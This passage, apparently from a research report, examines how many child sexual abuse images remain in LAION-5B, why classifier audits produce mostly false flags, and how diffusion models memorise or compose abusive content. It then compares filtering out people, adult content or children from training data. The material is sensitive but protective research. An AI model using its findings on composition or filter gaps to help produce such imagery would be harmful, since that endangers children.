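Other errors would make the estimate too high. Stanford's hashes include suspected images that nobody confirmed as illegal, and any legal ones wouldn't be on the Canadian Centre's list. If 300 of Stanford's 1,714 matches were legal, the estimate would fall to about 2,600. One stage of Stanford's search also concentrated on images that PhotoDNA had not matched, which would reduce the overlap.

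A third list would help show how much the lists depend on one another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that use this method, recommends at least three sources, though it found only one study that used three databases. The IWF's 18 matches are too few to help much. LAION could still publish how many entries matched each combination of lists, which would replace the guesswork about the overlap without revealing any links.

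Even with perfect data, the estimate would cover only material that at least one of the lists could match. If both people searching the bird archive looked only at colour photographs, their results couldn't be used to estimate how many black-and-white photographs showed herons.

| Basis of the estimate | Entries in LAION-5B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's hash matches | 2,236 | Misses altered copies and new material |
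| Stanford's suspected finds | 3,226 | Misses most dead links and whatever the search didn't select |
| Two-list illustration | 3,100–3,200 | The lists weren't independent |
| Stanford's finds plus 30–50% | 4,200–4,800 | Corrects mainly for dead links |
| Two to five times Stanford's finds | 6,500–16,000 | A guess, with no calculation behind it |

A total of several thousand seems more likely than LAION's one to two thousand, but the evidence doesn't rule out a much higher number.

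### Why most flags are wrong

Even the highest estimate in the table is about one entry in 360,000, so an accurate classifier can still flag far more legal images than illegal ones. Suppose that 2,236 of 5.8 billion images are illegal, and a developer runs a classifier with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% on all of them. It finds 2,214 of the illegal images and misses 22, but it also flags about 5.8 million legal ones, so only about 0.04% of its flags are correct. If 16,000 images were illegal, the share would still be below 0.3%.

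At the pace of Concentrix's review of NCMEC's list, nine moderators would need more than nine months to look once at each of the 5.8 million flagged images. In that review, nine moderators took about eight weeks to look at 538,922 files twice each. The comparison is rough. More than half of those files were videos, which take longer to review, but the moderators only had to agree or disagree with NCMEC's earlier decision.

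The reviewers would also make mistakes. If they mistook one innocent image in a thousand for CSAM, they would wrongly confirm 5,800 images, more than twice the number of real ones. In the experiment with Dutch police experts, Rottier and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Reviewers who couldn't see each other's votes scored 0.81 on videos but only 0.60 on images. Most images that a classifier wrongly flags may be easier to judge than the ones in the experiment, but a count of confirmed images still has its own margin of error, especially if only one person reviewed each image.

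For half of the classifier's flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 2.6 million. Its developer would have to test it on about eight million legal images without a single false flag to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

Auditors therefore filter in stages. The table below adds a second classifier with 90% recall, which checks only what the first one flagged. If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, the second wrongly flags one in a thousand of the innocent images it receives. In practice, the second is more likely to wrongly flag an image if the first did, so the last row assumes that it wrongly flags one in twenty.

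| Filtering | Innocent images flagged | Illegal images found | Illegal images missed | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier only | 5.8 million | 2,214 | 22 | 0.04% |
| Two classifiers, unrelated mistakes | 5,800 | 1,992 | 244 | 26% |
| Two classifiers, related mistakes | 290,000 | 1,992 | 244 | 0.7% |

At Concentrix's pace, nine moderators could check the flags in the second row in less than a day and those in the third in about two weeks. But the second classifier also wrongly clears 222 illegal images that the first one flagged. A developer who only wants to clean a dataset can avoid missing those images by deleting everything the first classifier flagged, which here is just 0.1% of the data.

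Amazon's 2025 scan had this problem in practice. Its tool wrongly flagged only one in every 1,800 to 8,200 innocent files, if the "billions" of files it scanned were between two and nine billion, yet 99.6% of its flags were wrong. In its letter to Grassley, Amazon said it had since added filters that substantially reduced the false positive rate, but it didn't say how many real matches those filters discard.

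A later stage can also recover files that an earlier one missed, as happened in Stanford's audit. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the audit, the first selection produced 27 PhotoDNA matches. A search for images similar to those 27 produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those still online, or about one in 22, a far higher rate than in the dataset as a whole. The first selection had therefore found fewer than a quarter of the 115 matches from the two stages. If the offline candidates had matched at the same rate, they would have added about 37 more.

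### Testing the audit itself

An auditor can measure recall by planting harmless test images. For example, they could take 1,000 photographs of birds, add their hashes to a private copy of the hotline's list, and put resized and recompressed versions of the photographs into the dataset. If the audit found 600 of them, its recall for that kind of copy would be about 60%, give or take three percentage points. For a link dataset, the auditor would have to put the test images online, so that the test also covered failed downloads. The test wouldn't measure how well a classifier recognises new CSAM, because a working classifier should ignore pictures of birds.

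A random sample assessed by a hotline could include new material, but for a large dataset the sample would have to be enormous. If reviewers looked at a million random images from LAION-5B and found nothing illegal, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about three per million. The dataset could still contain more than 17,000 illegal entries, which is more than Thiel's highest guess. An auditor would do better to divide the dataset by risk and take most of the sample from the riskiest part. If that part held 50 million images and a random sample of 100,000 contained nothing illegal, the auditor could be 95% confident that the part held fewer than about 1,500 illegal images, but the number in the rest of the dataset would remain uncertain.

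Sampling is much more practical for a collection like NudeNet, which has 700,000 pictures. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of the nearly 680 illegal images that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found there, and the number of other illegal images in the sample would give an estimate of how many the Centre missed. Nine moderators working at Concentrix's pace could review the whole collection once in about five weeks. A hotline could then run detection tools on the same pictures and measure the tools' recall against a nearly complete count, though the results might not apply to a general web crawl.

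LAION's account of its revision and Amazon's transparency report for 2025 both describe the results of a search, but neither describes a test of how much the search could find, such as one using planted images or random samples.

An auditor can test a search for unlisted material by withholding part of a hotline's hash list. They could hide a random fifth of the hashes, run the search with the rest, and count how many of the dataset's matches to the hidden hashes it finds. LAION's figures allow a rough version of this test, because Stanford's hashes covered about 55% of the entries that the Canadian Centre's list matched. But a classifier may have learned from images already on the lists, and would then do better on this test than on new material.

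Repeating a check with a newer list also shows what the first check missed. Thiel recommended this for online platforms in his interview with Hendrix. Platforms usually scan an image when someone uploads it, so they can miss images that people posted before scanning began or before a hotline added the hash. A dataset check can likewise miss images whose hashes were added later. LAION's lists date from no later than July 2024, so any further match with a current list would be a file that LAION missed. LAION's second check against the IWF's image hashes found six more files, though that check also covered more categories.

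Finally, an overall count can hide large differences between parts of a dataset. LAION published its matches separately for entries with English captions, captions in other languages and captions whose language its software couldn't identify:

| Captions | Canadian Centre matches | Stanford matches | Stanford matches per Canadian Centre match |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 459 | 788 | 1.7 |
| Other languages | 390 | 487 | 1.2 |
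| Language not identified | 280 | 439 | 1.6 |

Stanford's hashes found fewer matches relative to the Canadian Centre's list among entries with non-English captions than among those with English captions. Stanford's search may have worked less well outside English, perhaps because it relied partly on captions. The Centre's list might also have better coverage of images with non-English captions. LAION's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

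A breakdown by type of website would be just as useful. MediaPost reported that Stanford's matches came from mainstream social networks and blog hosts as well as pornography sites. Websites that recompress every upload should produce few exact matches even if they host many copies of listed images, so a low count there could reflect poor recall. Auditors should publish these results only for broad types of website, because a ranking of individual sites would help people find the material.

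## What illegal files add to a model beyond what legal images teach it

An imperfect audit leaves some illegal files in the dataset. How much they matter depends on how the model became able to generate CSAM. It may have learned from illegal files in its training data, or it may rely on composition, combining what it learned about children from ordinary photographs with what it learned about sexual activity from legal pornography. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out that the American legal definition has two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, which a model can learn separately.

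Before the Stanford audit, researchers thought that models produced CSAM only by combining two separate "buckets" of images, adult pornography and harmless photos of children (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*). Six months before the audit, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) reported that people were making CSAM with the same open-source models and techniques that hobbyists had developed for adult content.

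The audit found illegal files in the training data but didn't test what any model had learned from them. The Stanford Internet Observatory announced that popular image models were "trained directly on CSAM", and O'Brien and Hadero went further than the audit when they wrote that the illegal images had made it easier for AI systems to produce realistic fakes.

Thiel was more cautious. He wrote in his report, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that the amount of CSAM in LAION-5B didn't necessarily mean that this material "drastically influences" a model's output beyond what the model could produce by combining concepts. He thought that it "likely does still exert influence", and that repeated copies were a particular problem because they reinforced images of specific victims. He told Hendrix that the first models could produce CSAM because they had trained on images of children and of adult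 sexual activity as well as on CSAM, and were "really good at combining concepts". Thiel allowed for both explanations but didn't say how much each contributed.

### When a model reproduces a training image

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to remove it. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, usually guided by a text description. The result is normally new, but sometimes it is a near-copy of a training picture, which is called memorisation.

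Preventing such copies is reason enough to remove an abuse image before training, for the sake of the child in it, even if the model can still compose new abuse images from legal material.

The best-known test of memorisation is in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023). The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 500 pictures from each. Among these 175 million pictures, they found near-copies of 94 training images by a strict measure of pixel difference, and of 109 when they judged by eye. They also tested Imagen, a larger Google model, and looked for copies of images that resembled little else in the training data.

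| Model | Training images tested | Images reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

Most of the images that Stable Diffusion reproduced had at least 100 near-copies in its training data, though 100 copies were only about one in a million of its training images. However, the three unusual images that Imagen reproduced each appeared only once. Nasr and colleagues thought that Imagen memorised more because it was larger and had trained for longer on a smaller dataset. They also trained 16 much smaller models on halves of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny images, and recovered 1,280 images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

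These results are for models from 2022, but later work has confirmed the main finding. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing duplicates reduces memorisation, and that the success rate of extraction clearly rises with the number of copies. But removing duplicates doesn't eliminate memorisation. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images from newer systems, including Midjourney v4, and found that models still reproduced training pictures largely intact even when their developers had removed duplicates. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that copying part of a picture is harder to detect and prevent than copying the whole.

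Researchers have also mostly found copies of images they knew to look for, so the published counts are minimums. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods relied on help such as known captions or access to the training set.

A model trained on LAION-5B probably memorised few abuse images. Thiel found duplicates among the dataset's abuse images, but LAION's later clean-up matched only 2,236 entries in all, so at most 22 pictures could have had 100 copies each among those entries. Altered copies that the exact hashes missed would raise that number, and a model like Imagen might memorise a picture from fewer copies.

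Hash lists are well suited to preventing this kind of harm, because a picture spread widely enough to appear many times in a web crawl is also likely to have reached a hotline. A developer can reduce the risk further by removing all near-duplicates, which requires no hotline list. But that usually leaves one copy of each picture, so it can't replace hash matching.

### Whether a few thousand files can matter

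A model can also depict a person without copying any photograph. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture that didn't closely match any training image. They didn't count this as memorisation, but a new, recognisable picture of an abuse victim could harm that person as much as an existing one.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated the imitation threshold, which is the number of training images a model needs before it can imitate a person or an artist's style. They compared different people within existing models. Training many models on datasets that differed only in the number of pictures of one person would have been ideal, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a person with 100,000 available pictures.

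For each of several hundred celebrities, they estimated how many images in the training data showed that person. They generated 1,000 pictures of each one and used face-recognition software to measure how closely these resembled the real photographs. After sorting the celebrities from rarest to most common, they looked for the point at which the resemblance jumped. They did the same for politicians and for two sets of art styles:

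| Subject | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 (2.3 billion images) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (5.85 billion images) |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise the range as 200 to 600 images, although three of their own eight figures are below 200.

These results suggest that a few thousand illegal files among billions could be enough to affect a model. The 364 images Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a celebrity are one in 6.3 million of the 2.3 billion entries with English captions. LAION's clean-up matched at least 788 illegal or suspected illegal entries with English captions, or one in 2.9 million. These entries were therefore more common than the pictures of some people whom Stable Diffusion could imitate.

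The size of the dataset also seems to matter less than one might expect. The dataset for version 2.1 was about two and a half times as large, but the thresholds rose by only 20% to 65%, and the study attributes the rise to a different text encoder (the part of the model that interprets the user's words). Size probably matters less because a person's name identifies their pictures, so the billions of images that don't mention the name interfere little.

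But illegal files vary more than pictures of one celebrity. They show many victims in different scenes, and their captions often don't describe them plainly. Verma and colleagues found that such differences affect imitation. Stable Diffusion imitated one celebrity, Cacee Cobb, poorly even though the dataset had 706 pictures of her, because she was alone in only six. Politicians were pictured alone about twice as often as celebrities, which may be why their threshold was lower.

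The thresholds are also rough. One actress seemed to be an exception because the model produced a good likeness of her from only 172 images, until the researchers found another 12,177 under a different spelling of her name. When 15 volunteers rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, their ratings agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time. The method also assumes that every picture of a person contributes equally, which the researchers doubt.

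For individual victims, the thresholds are fairly reassuring, because fewer than ten children could have had as many as 234 pictures each among the 2,236 matched entries. The thresholds are weaker evidence on whether the files as a group could have taught a model what abuse images in general look like, because nobody has measured a threshold for such a varied category. They also apply only to a model's original training. Someone who later trains a model specifically to imitate a subject needs far fewer pictures.

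### How models combine what they learned separately

If a model can already produce abuse images by combining what it learned from legal ones, the illegal files may add little to its general ability. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) examines how the ability to combine concepts develops, using simple shapes.

Each picture showed one shape, which was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, making eight possible combinations. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures of only four combinations: a large red circle and three shapes that each differed from it in one property. They then asked the model for the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed from every training picture in at least two properties.

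The model learned rough shapes and sizes within four passes through the training data. It drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour, until about the tenth pass. Around the twentieth, it began to produce blue shapes that differed from the training pictures in one property. The small blue triangle appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth pass, long after the model had learned to reproduce its training pictures.

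Okawa and colleagues explain this by multiplying probabilities. A picture of a small blue triangle is correct only if its size, colour and shape are all correct. If the model gets each property right half the time, independently, it gets all three right one time in eight. At 90% for each property, it gets all three right 73% of the time. In their experiment, the model had already learned shape and size, so colour limited its accuracy.

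They also describe a toy model in which a learner has the same chance *p* of acquiring each skill at every step and never forgets one. The chance that it has acquired all *n* skills after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. With a 10% chance at each step, the results are:

| Steps | Chance of having one given skill | Chance of having all three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% |
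| 20 | 88% | 68% |
| 30 | 96% | 88% |

The single skill improves fastest at the start, while the combination improves slowly at first and then catches up. The catch-up looks sudden partly because of the scoring, and giving partial credit for each correct property would show smoother progress. For illegal content, however, what matters is whether the model can produce the whole combination. If a developer tests a half-trained model and finds that it can't produce a harmful combination, the model may need to learn only one more skill to do so.

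The experiment also suggests that a model can need a minimum number of examples to learn an ingredient. When Okawa and colleagues varied the number of pictures in one training category from 0 to 300, the model learned colour after about 10 examples but needed more to learn shape. They concluded that a filter might not have to be perfect, as long as it left fewer harmful examples than the threshold. This is encouraging for an auditor who can't find everything, but the threshold differed between colour and shape even in this very simple task, so the experiment doesn't establish a safe number for photographs.

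Okawa and colleagues partly reproduced the results with CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, using gender, hair colour and smiling as the three properties. The models generally learned combinations closer to the training data first, though one unseen combination appeared earlier than expected. The researchers warn against applying their findings directly to large commercial models.

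### Blond hair and glasses

Kale and colleagues tested composition on a proxy concept, a harmless combination that stands in for an illegal one. They trained models on CelebA portraits of blond people without glasses and of people with glasses who weren't blond. The models produced some images of blond people in glasses, even though the training data contained none.

Each model had 295 million parameters and trained on 4,000 pictures of people with the chosen hair colour. The researchers varied the number of pictures with glasses from 64 to 4,000. With 750 of them, about 0.1% of the generated pictures showed a blond person in glasses. With 1,000, the share was 1.5%. This large increase from a third more data fits the sharp thresholds that Okawa and colleagues had found.

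A second test, which used black hair instead of blond, gave a more worrying result. It generated pictures in a way meant to show what the model could do, whereas the first test had measured what it tended to do. With 250 pictures of glasses, 27% of the generated pictures showed the unseen combination, and with only 64, 9% did.

The model therefore had the ability even below the apparent threshold in the first test. The two tests used different hair colours, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large to attribute confidently to hair colour. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may help but that "the bar is high". A developer who checks only what a model usually produces could easily underestimate what a determined user can get from it.

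The experiment shows that small models can combine two things they have only seen apart, but not how often a large model would do so with more complex material. Glasses are a much simpler addition to a portrait than anything that makes an image illegal. Creţu and colleagues, who tested filtered models using children wearing glasses as a proxy, acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that they can't lawfully check how well the proxy represents it.

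### Where composition fails

Image models are still unreliable at some combinations. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models on pictures of simple coloured shapes, leaving out some pairings of shape and colour. They kept the total at about 15,000 pictures and varied how many pairings these covered. The models got about 40% of the unseen pairings right when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and all of them right when it appeared in six or more. Adding more pictures of the same pairings did not consistently help.

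Repeated copies of one picture increase the risk that a model will memorise it, but they probably teach the model little about other pictures. The number of different scenes is likely to matter more for general ability. An audit that counts illegal dataset entries doesn't measure memorisation risk or the effect on general ability very well. It would be more informative if it reported the number of distinct images and how many copies there are of each.

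The models were much worse at going beyond the range of their training data. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Some pairs of attributes also stayed difficult to combine, however many training examples the models had. When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with the number of objects, even models trained on three-quarters of the possible combinations drew the right shape only 10% of the time.

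Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found a similar pattern in scenes with several objects. Their models became less accurate on unseen combinations as more combinations were left out of training. The models were best at giving each object the right colour, worse at drawing the right number of objects, and worst at placing objects correctly relative to each other. More training data helped but didn't close the gap. In a more realistic version with everyday objects, models trained without any images of two objects together often drew only one of them.

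A model that fails in this way tends to produce something familiar. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), a model that had never seen a large blue triangle drew a large red one instead. The same study found that composition got worse when the model received descriptions in words instead of an exact code for each property. Experiments that use such codes, including those with shapes, may therefore make composition look easier than it is for a model that takes written prompts.

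However, commercial models learn from far more varied data. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) examined the internal activity of two text-to-image models and found that they represented animals, styles, actions and foods in clearly separate groups. Such separation may help a model change one part of a picture without affecting the rest.

Relying on these failures for protection would be unwise. The web contains an enormous variety of legal pictures of children and of adults, and variety helps composition most. A user can also generate many pictures and discard the failures. But the failures are a reason to think that illegal files add something. Even a few direct examples could teach a model that composes badly what it can't work out from legal images, though they would probably make little difference to a model that composes well.

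### The comparison that nobody has published

No published experiment has tested what the illegal files add by training the same model with and without them and comparing how often each version produces CSAM.

Testing what illegal files add to a model would require someone to hold the files, train a model on them and then generate CSAM to measure the result. The law restricts all three steps, and in the United States only the police may do all of them. Even the police would be deliberately making new abuse images, which many people would consider wrong whatever the experiment revealed.

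Comparing models trained with and without the illegal files would also be expensive. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars, and a single pair of models might not be enough. When Sethi and colleagues trained ten models to rotate an arrow, changing only the random starting point, four handled unfamiliar angles well, three were middling and three failed badly. A difference between two models could therefore be due to chance. The effect of a few thousand files may well be small, so researchers would need to train several models of each kind to detect it.

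Comparing existing models doesn't isolate the effect of illegal files either. Developers filtered much of the sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not for version 1.5. The filter removed a lot of legal pornography along with any CSAM, and the two versions also use different text encoders. If version 2.1 is worse at producing CSAM, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from removing illegal files.

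Researchers could lawfully run the experiment with a proxy. They could train models on many pictures of herons and many of people in hats, then add 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 pictures of herons in hats. This would measure how much direct examples add when a model has already learned the parts separately. The glasses experiment by Kale and colleagues doesn't answer this question, because it varied the amount of one part but never added examples of the combination.

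Another approach, data attribution, estimates how much particular training images contributed to a model's output. One method is to train hundreds of models on different random parts of a dataset, then compare the models that saw a given image with those that didn't. Nasr and colleagues considered a method of this kind for finding unusual images but rejected it because it takes too much computation for large models. A method that needs less computation would have to estimate an image's influence from a single finished model.

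With such a method, an authorised body could investigate whether a model's harmful outputs depended more on known abuse images or on legal pictures. The body would still need access to the model, the illegal files and an illegal output to analyse. Creţu and colleagues also suggest studying which pictures of children contribute to a model's ability to generate CSAM, since a distant child in a crowd may contribute much less than a portrait.

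Membership inference tests only whether a particular image was in the training data. In tests on small CIFAR-10 models, Nasr and colleagues correctly identified about 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of others. This could help a victim who suspects that a company trained on pictures of her, but it wouldn't show that those pictures changed what the model can generate. Their method also requires training extra models with and without each image, so using it on CSAM would face much the same legal barrier as the direct experiment.

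Attribution estimates can be wrong, so researchers would first have to test them on harmless images. If a method attributed a model's ability to generate herons in hats to 100 photographs, they could retrain the model without those photographs and check whether it could still generate herons in hats. Nobody outside a police force could lawfully run the same test with CSAM.

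## Choosing which legal data to remove as well

If a model can produce abuse images through composition, the developer has to remove at least one of the legal concepts it combines, as well as the illegal files, from the training data. This is called component filtering. In Creţu and colleagues' formulation, the developer picks a concept *C*, finds the set *D_C* of all images in the dataset *D* that show it, and trains the model on the rest, *D* \ *D_C*. To prevent pictures of herons in hats, the developer could remove either all images of herons or all images of hats. Either choice would also remove any images of herons in hats that an earlier search had missed.

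An image generator can produce CSAM by combining what it learned from legal images of children and from adult sexual content. To prevent this, a developer can remove one of the two from the training data or, more drastically, remove all images of people. OpenAI removed images of people from the training data of one version of its image generator GLIDE, and Stability AI removed adult sexual content for Stable Diffusion 2. Thorn recommends removing images of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content.

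| | All people | Adult sexual content | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate share of web images | 42% | 3% | 7% |
| How clear the boundary is | Fairly clear, since nobody has to judge age or sexual content | Vague, and in practice set by a classifier's threshold | Clear in law, but hard to see in teenagers |
| What the model loses | Every picture with a person in it | Sexual images and probably some nudity in art | Childhood, and some of the scenes that children appear in |

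These shares are only roughly comparable because the figures for people and children come from the Conceptual Captions dataset, while the 3% is the share of LAION-5B that LAION's classifier tagged as sexual.

### Removing all people

For *GLIDE* (2021), OpenAI's team labelled several thousand random images and trained a classifier to recognise people and human-like objects. They tuned it to miss fewer than 1% of the images that showed people. They then ran it on 1,024 new images, looked through the ones it had classified as containing nobody, and found no people.

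That is a small test for a dataset of several hundred million images. Even if the classifier had got all 1,024 right, the team could be 95% confident only that people appeared in fewer than about 0.3% of the images it let through. Hundreds of thousands of pictures of people could have remained. Still, in adversarial tests of the filtered model, the team never got it to produce a recognisable human.

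The filtered model was also much worse at drawing unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, than a model of the same size trained on the full dataset. It even drew orange triangles less faithfully, which the team attributed to its smaller dataset. The team had also removed violent images and hate symbols, so removing images of people wasn't the only cause.

Filtering the training data also doesn't remove what a reused component has already learned. This matters because developers usually train only the part of an image generator that produces the picture and take the text encoder from an older model. When the team combined the filtered model with a public version of CLIP, which had learned from unfiltered images, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions. CLIP did about as well with another public image model, so the filtered model added little to what people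 could already do.

*Who's in and who's out?* notes that removing people from the training data would also prevent some deepfakes of politicians, but warns that software for detecting people has biases and would miss some people. The commercial objection is probably decisive. Creţu and colleagues note that a model that can't depict people is far less general than any existing commercial or open model, and that few customers would want it.

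### Removing adult content

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the model could not be allowed to generate both children and pornography, because the combination would be disastrous. The company chose to remove the pornography.

"Sexually explicit conduct" is difficult to define. Stability AI used the score from LAION's classifier instead of writing a definition, so its choice of threshold determined what counted as explicit, and that threshold changed within weeks. According to *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), the company filtered the data for version 2.0 strictly, then made version 2.1 by training the same model further on much more leniently filtered data.

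*Selective Amnesia* (2023) compared version 2.1 with the unfiltered version 1.4. Each model generated 4,703 images from a public set of prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures, and the NudeNet detector counted exposed body parts:

| Detections | Version 1.4 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 295 | 154 | −48% |
| Buttocks | 40 | 24 | −40% |
| Female genitalia | 23 | 14 | −39% |
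| Male genitalia | 6 | 6 | 0% |

Nudity therefore fell by somewhat less than half. NudeNet's smaller counts are unreliable. When the researchers checked images from their own model, six that NudeNet had flagged for female genitalia showed none.

*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also found that version 2.1 could generate nudity, and concluded that simple dataset filtering can't completely erase it. Version 2.1 is a poor test of that claim, because Stability AI had relaxed its filter. But *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that even version 2.0, which used the strict filter, could still generate nudity.

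The effect on what people did with the models was much larger. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted explicit images and models on Civitai. They included SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023:

| | Versions 1.x | Versions 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for explicit images | more than 179,000 | 128 | more than 300,000 |
| Models tagged as explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
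| Explicit models per 100 others | 49 | 20 | 69 |

The filter doesn't account for all of this difference. The ratios imply that users shared about 76,000 non-explicit models based on versions 1.x and about 930 based on versions 2.x. Explicit models were 200 times rarer for version 2, but non-explicit models were also 80 times rarer, so most of the difference is due to hobbyists barely using version 2 at all.

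The explicit-content filter was one reason users avoided Stable Diffusion 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues quote a user who said the community had abandoned the model because it couldn't generate explicit content. But version 2.0 was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating living artists, which Mostaque attributed to the new text encoder rather than the filter.

Users accused Stability AI of censorship. The Decoder quotes a moderator of a community for explicit AI art, who argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain subjects. Mostaque replied that no critic had explained why a company should publish a model that had learned from both explicit images and images of children, and that anyone who wanted explicit content could train the model further on it. The second point weakens the safety argument, because version 2 had still learned from images of children, and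 a user who trained it on explicit content would again have a model that had learned from both.

Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI gave in to the backlash and went back to training on explicit images with SDXL. They infer this mainly from how people used the model, because its technical report doesn't discuss explicit training data. Stability AI has said that it trained its later models on filtered data. Both claims could be true if the later filter was narrower or more lenient.

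### What developers report now

There is little evidence on current practice, particularly for models that anyone can download. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular families of open-weight video models. Only one report mentioned filtering explicit content from the training data, in a single sentence that didn't say how strict the filter was. That family was among the most popular for making explicit videos. When the researchers wrote to all ten developers, a second developer replied that it had used some kind of filter but gave no details. The other eight had reported nothing about filtering.

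Some of the eight developers may filter without saying so, and the researchers read only reports in English. But a developer that removed adult content carefully would have good reason to mention it, so Stability AI's 2022 decision doesn't seem to have become normal practice among developers of open-weight models.

Companies that keep their weights private have made more promises. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had filtered explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data, and Runway says it now keeps sexual content out of its data. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual deepfakes of particular people on a large scale. But OpenAI also blocked prompts, checked outputs and suspended users, so it's unclear how much the data filter contributed.

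### Removing children

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend that developers remove either depictions of children or adult content from their training data. Thorn considers Stable Diffusion 1.5 unusually dangerous partly because its developers trained it on both explicit images of adults and harmless images of minors.

This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on how much adult content may remain before a developer has to remove images of children. Suppose that 3% of two billion images are sexual and a filter misses one in twenty of them. Three million sexual images would remain, so the compromise, taken literally, would still require the developer to remove images of children. A developer that treats the dataset as clean is assuming that three million images are too few to matter.

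Creţu and colleagues studied removing images of children because the concept "child" is narrower than "person" and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". They include any depiction of a human under 18, even if it shows only part of the body. Drawings, paintings and sculptures count too, because a model might learn a child's shape from a statue and then render it as a photograph.

The definition comes from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025), where an image counts as showing a child if someone in it looks more likely than not to be under 18. The researchers downloaded 2.27 million images from Conceptual Captions, used software to select the 42% that showed people, and drew 10,000 of those at random. Two of the researchers labelled every image. They found 1,675 with a child and 8,262 without, and couldn't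 agree on 63.

That is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98, far above the 0.60 that Dutch police experts reached when they classified suspected abuse images. The comparison favors the researchers, because the 63 disputes are only those that remained after they had discussed their disagreements. The result still suggests that people can apply the definition to most pictures, though doing so is much harder for software.

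### The child-detection benchmark

In December 2025, Creţu and colleagues published tests of more than 20 ways to detect children automatically. They used the 10,000 images from Conceptual Captions and another 2,000 from LAION-Face, a part of LAION-400M in which every picture contains a detectable face. They labelled the LAION-Face images themselves and found 237 with a child and 1,748 without, leaving 15 in dispute.

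Some methods estimated age from faces, and one also used bodies. Others used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, to check whether the image showed a child. Caption-based methods either searched for words from a list or used a language model to check whether the caption suggested a child. The researchers also combined pairs of methods, flagging an image if either detected a child.

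These methods had the highest recall:

| Dataset | Information used | Best method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Caption | DeepSeek-V3, a language model | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% | 7.3 |
| Conceptual Captions | Image | LLaVA, a vision-language model | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% | 0.16 |
| Conceptual Captions | Both | LLaVA and a word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% | 0.17 |
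| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% | 7.0 |
| LAION-Face | Image | Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face analyser | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% | 0.52 |
| LAION-Face | Both | Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% | 7.5 |

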